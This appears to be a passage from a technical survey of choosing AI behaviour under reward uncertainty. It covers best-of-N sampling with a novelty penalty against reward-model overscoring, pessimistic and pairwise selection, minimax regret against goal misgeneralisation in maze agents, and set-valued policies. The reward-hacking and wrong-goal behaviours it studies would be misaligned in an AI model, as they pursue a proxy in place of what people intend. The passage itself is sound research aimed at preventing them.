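A system can also use a reward model without further training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N makes the responses more likely to include a good one, but also a bad one that the reward model scores too highly.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the score of each unusual response. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so its error serves as the penalty. They trained the network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table shows the accuracy of a model with three billion parameters at N = 512.

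| Problem set | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three, and on GSM8K it also raised the best accuracy at any N from 79.3% to 82.6%. In one example, a long response with the wrong answer fell from first to 996th out of 1,000. In another, a short correct response in the required format rose from 976th to first.

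However, the penalty measures how unfamiliar a response is, not how low its true reward could be. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model completely and chose the most typical response. These results support staying close to familiar behaviour more than maximising worst-case value. A network that predicted the features more accurately was no better at choosing responses, apparently because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

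*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies the same choice mathematically. In its model, each response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and at least one candidate is probably good. The system starts with a class of possible reward functions and keeps those that fit its training examples. The paper's pessimistic method scores each response by the lowest reward that any remaining function assigns it.

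Pessimism works in one of their examples, where the responses have a fixed order and all those up to an unknown cutoff are good. If the candidates are responses 3 and 5, and at least one is good, then response 3 must be good. Pessimism gives response 3 a reward of 1 and response 5 a reward of 0.

The pessimistic method fails in an example with two responses, A and B. On every prompt except one, A is good and B might be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, B is good and A might be good or bad, but the system doesn't know which prompt that is. On any new prompt, it's possible that only A is good or that only B is good, so the method gives both a reward of 0 and has no basis for choosing.

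The sensible choice is A, which can be wrong on only one prompt. But applying minimax regret to each prompt separately would not favor A either, since choosing the wrong response has a regret of 1 either way. The problem comes from judging each prompt in isolation, not from the worst-case value rule itself. If we apply that rule to whole policies over 100 equally likely new prompts, with one reward function for all the prompts, always choosing A guarantees a good response 99% of the time, while tossing a coin guarantees only 50%.

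Hanneke and colleagues avoid the problem by learning to compare responses in pairs. Their system compares every pair of candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins. If it is right whenever one response is good and the other bad, every good response beats every bad one, so the winner is good. They prove exactly which classes of reward functions a system can learn well enough to choose reliably. A class fails if it allows arbitrarily large collections of response pairs in which knowing the better response in some pairs gives no information about the others.

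### Minimax regret over environments

An agent trained on the correct reward can also pursue the wrong goal, if its training rarely distinguishes that goal from the intended one. This is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, a mouse that learns in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to that corner rather than to the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether minimax regret can prevent this.

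They prove two main results about training that finds a nearly optimal policy:

1. Ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of mazes, can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. If only 1% of mazes separate the two goals and the most an agent can earn in a maze is 1, then going to the corner costs at most 0.01 on average. Training that is accurate only to within 0.01 may settle for that.
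2. Training that minimises the maximum regret over all mazes does not have this problem. If its result is within 0.01 of the minimum, the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible reward on any mix of the same mazes.

They then trained agents in three small grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first world and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and could learn to collect keys for their own sake. Ordinary training failed in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of the mazes separated the goals, while 1% was enough in the dish world.

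The regret-based methods kept a collection of mazes where the agent's estimated regret was high, and trained on those more often. In the corner world, all of them succeeded when only 1% of mazes separated the goals. The most capable method also made small changes to the mazes in its collection. When it used exact regrets, it succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share of goal-separating mazes the researchers tested, down to 0.001%.

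Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in each maze, which is usually unknown. The more realistic version estimated this score as the highest the agent had achieved in that maze. In the key world, the agent rarely opened many chests by chance when chests were scarce, so this estimate was too low in the mazes that mattered most. With this estimate, the method that edited mazes did worse than ordinary training.

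These experiments support minimax regret over a reward set only by analogy. The adversary chooses the maze, but the true reward is known throughout training. The agent also sees which maze it is in, so a perfect policy has no regret in any maze. An agent that knows only that its reward lies in a set can't see which reward is correct, so some regret is usually unavoidable. For instance, if the agent can either do nothing or take an act worth 10 or −1, acting is the better option but could still have a regret of 1.

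Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that maximising the worst-case value can also lead to the wrong goal if some mazes offer little reward to any policy. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, every policy earns 0 there, so all policies have the same worst-case value and the rule can't distinguish them. A reward set can cause the same problem. If one candidate reward gives every policy a value of −20 and no other candidate gives a value that low, the worst-case value rule ranks all policies equally. That reward doesn't affect the minimax regret choice, because every policy has zero regret under it.

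### Agents that keep several options

None of these experiments tests an agent that chooses by maximality or E-admissibility. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) comes close to E-admissibility, because its analysis uses the set of policies that could still be optimal given people's answers so far. But it uses this set to show that the method selects useful trajectories for people to compare, not to choose the agent's policy.

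*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) returns a set of actions for each state when both rewards and transitions are uncertain. It makes these sets as large as possible while keeping the loss against the best policy below a limit, however actions are chosen from them at each step. Lutz and colleagues also prepare several policies, but their agent learns the true model before it picks one, whereas here the person or program choosing actions never needs to learn it.

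Like maximality, this approach can permit several policies, but it is more cautious. If we apply it to the delivery robot's whole policies with a regret limit of 0.70, the robot may run P3 or P5, whose maximum regrets are 0.60 and 0.53. Maximality also permits P1 and P2, whose maximum regrets are 1.76 and 1.60. A limit below 0.53 would rule out every policy. The limit also has to be in units that mean the same thing under every reward, which maximality doesn't require.
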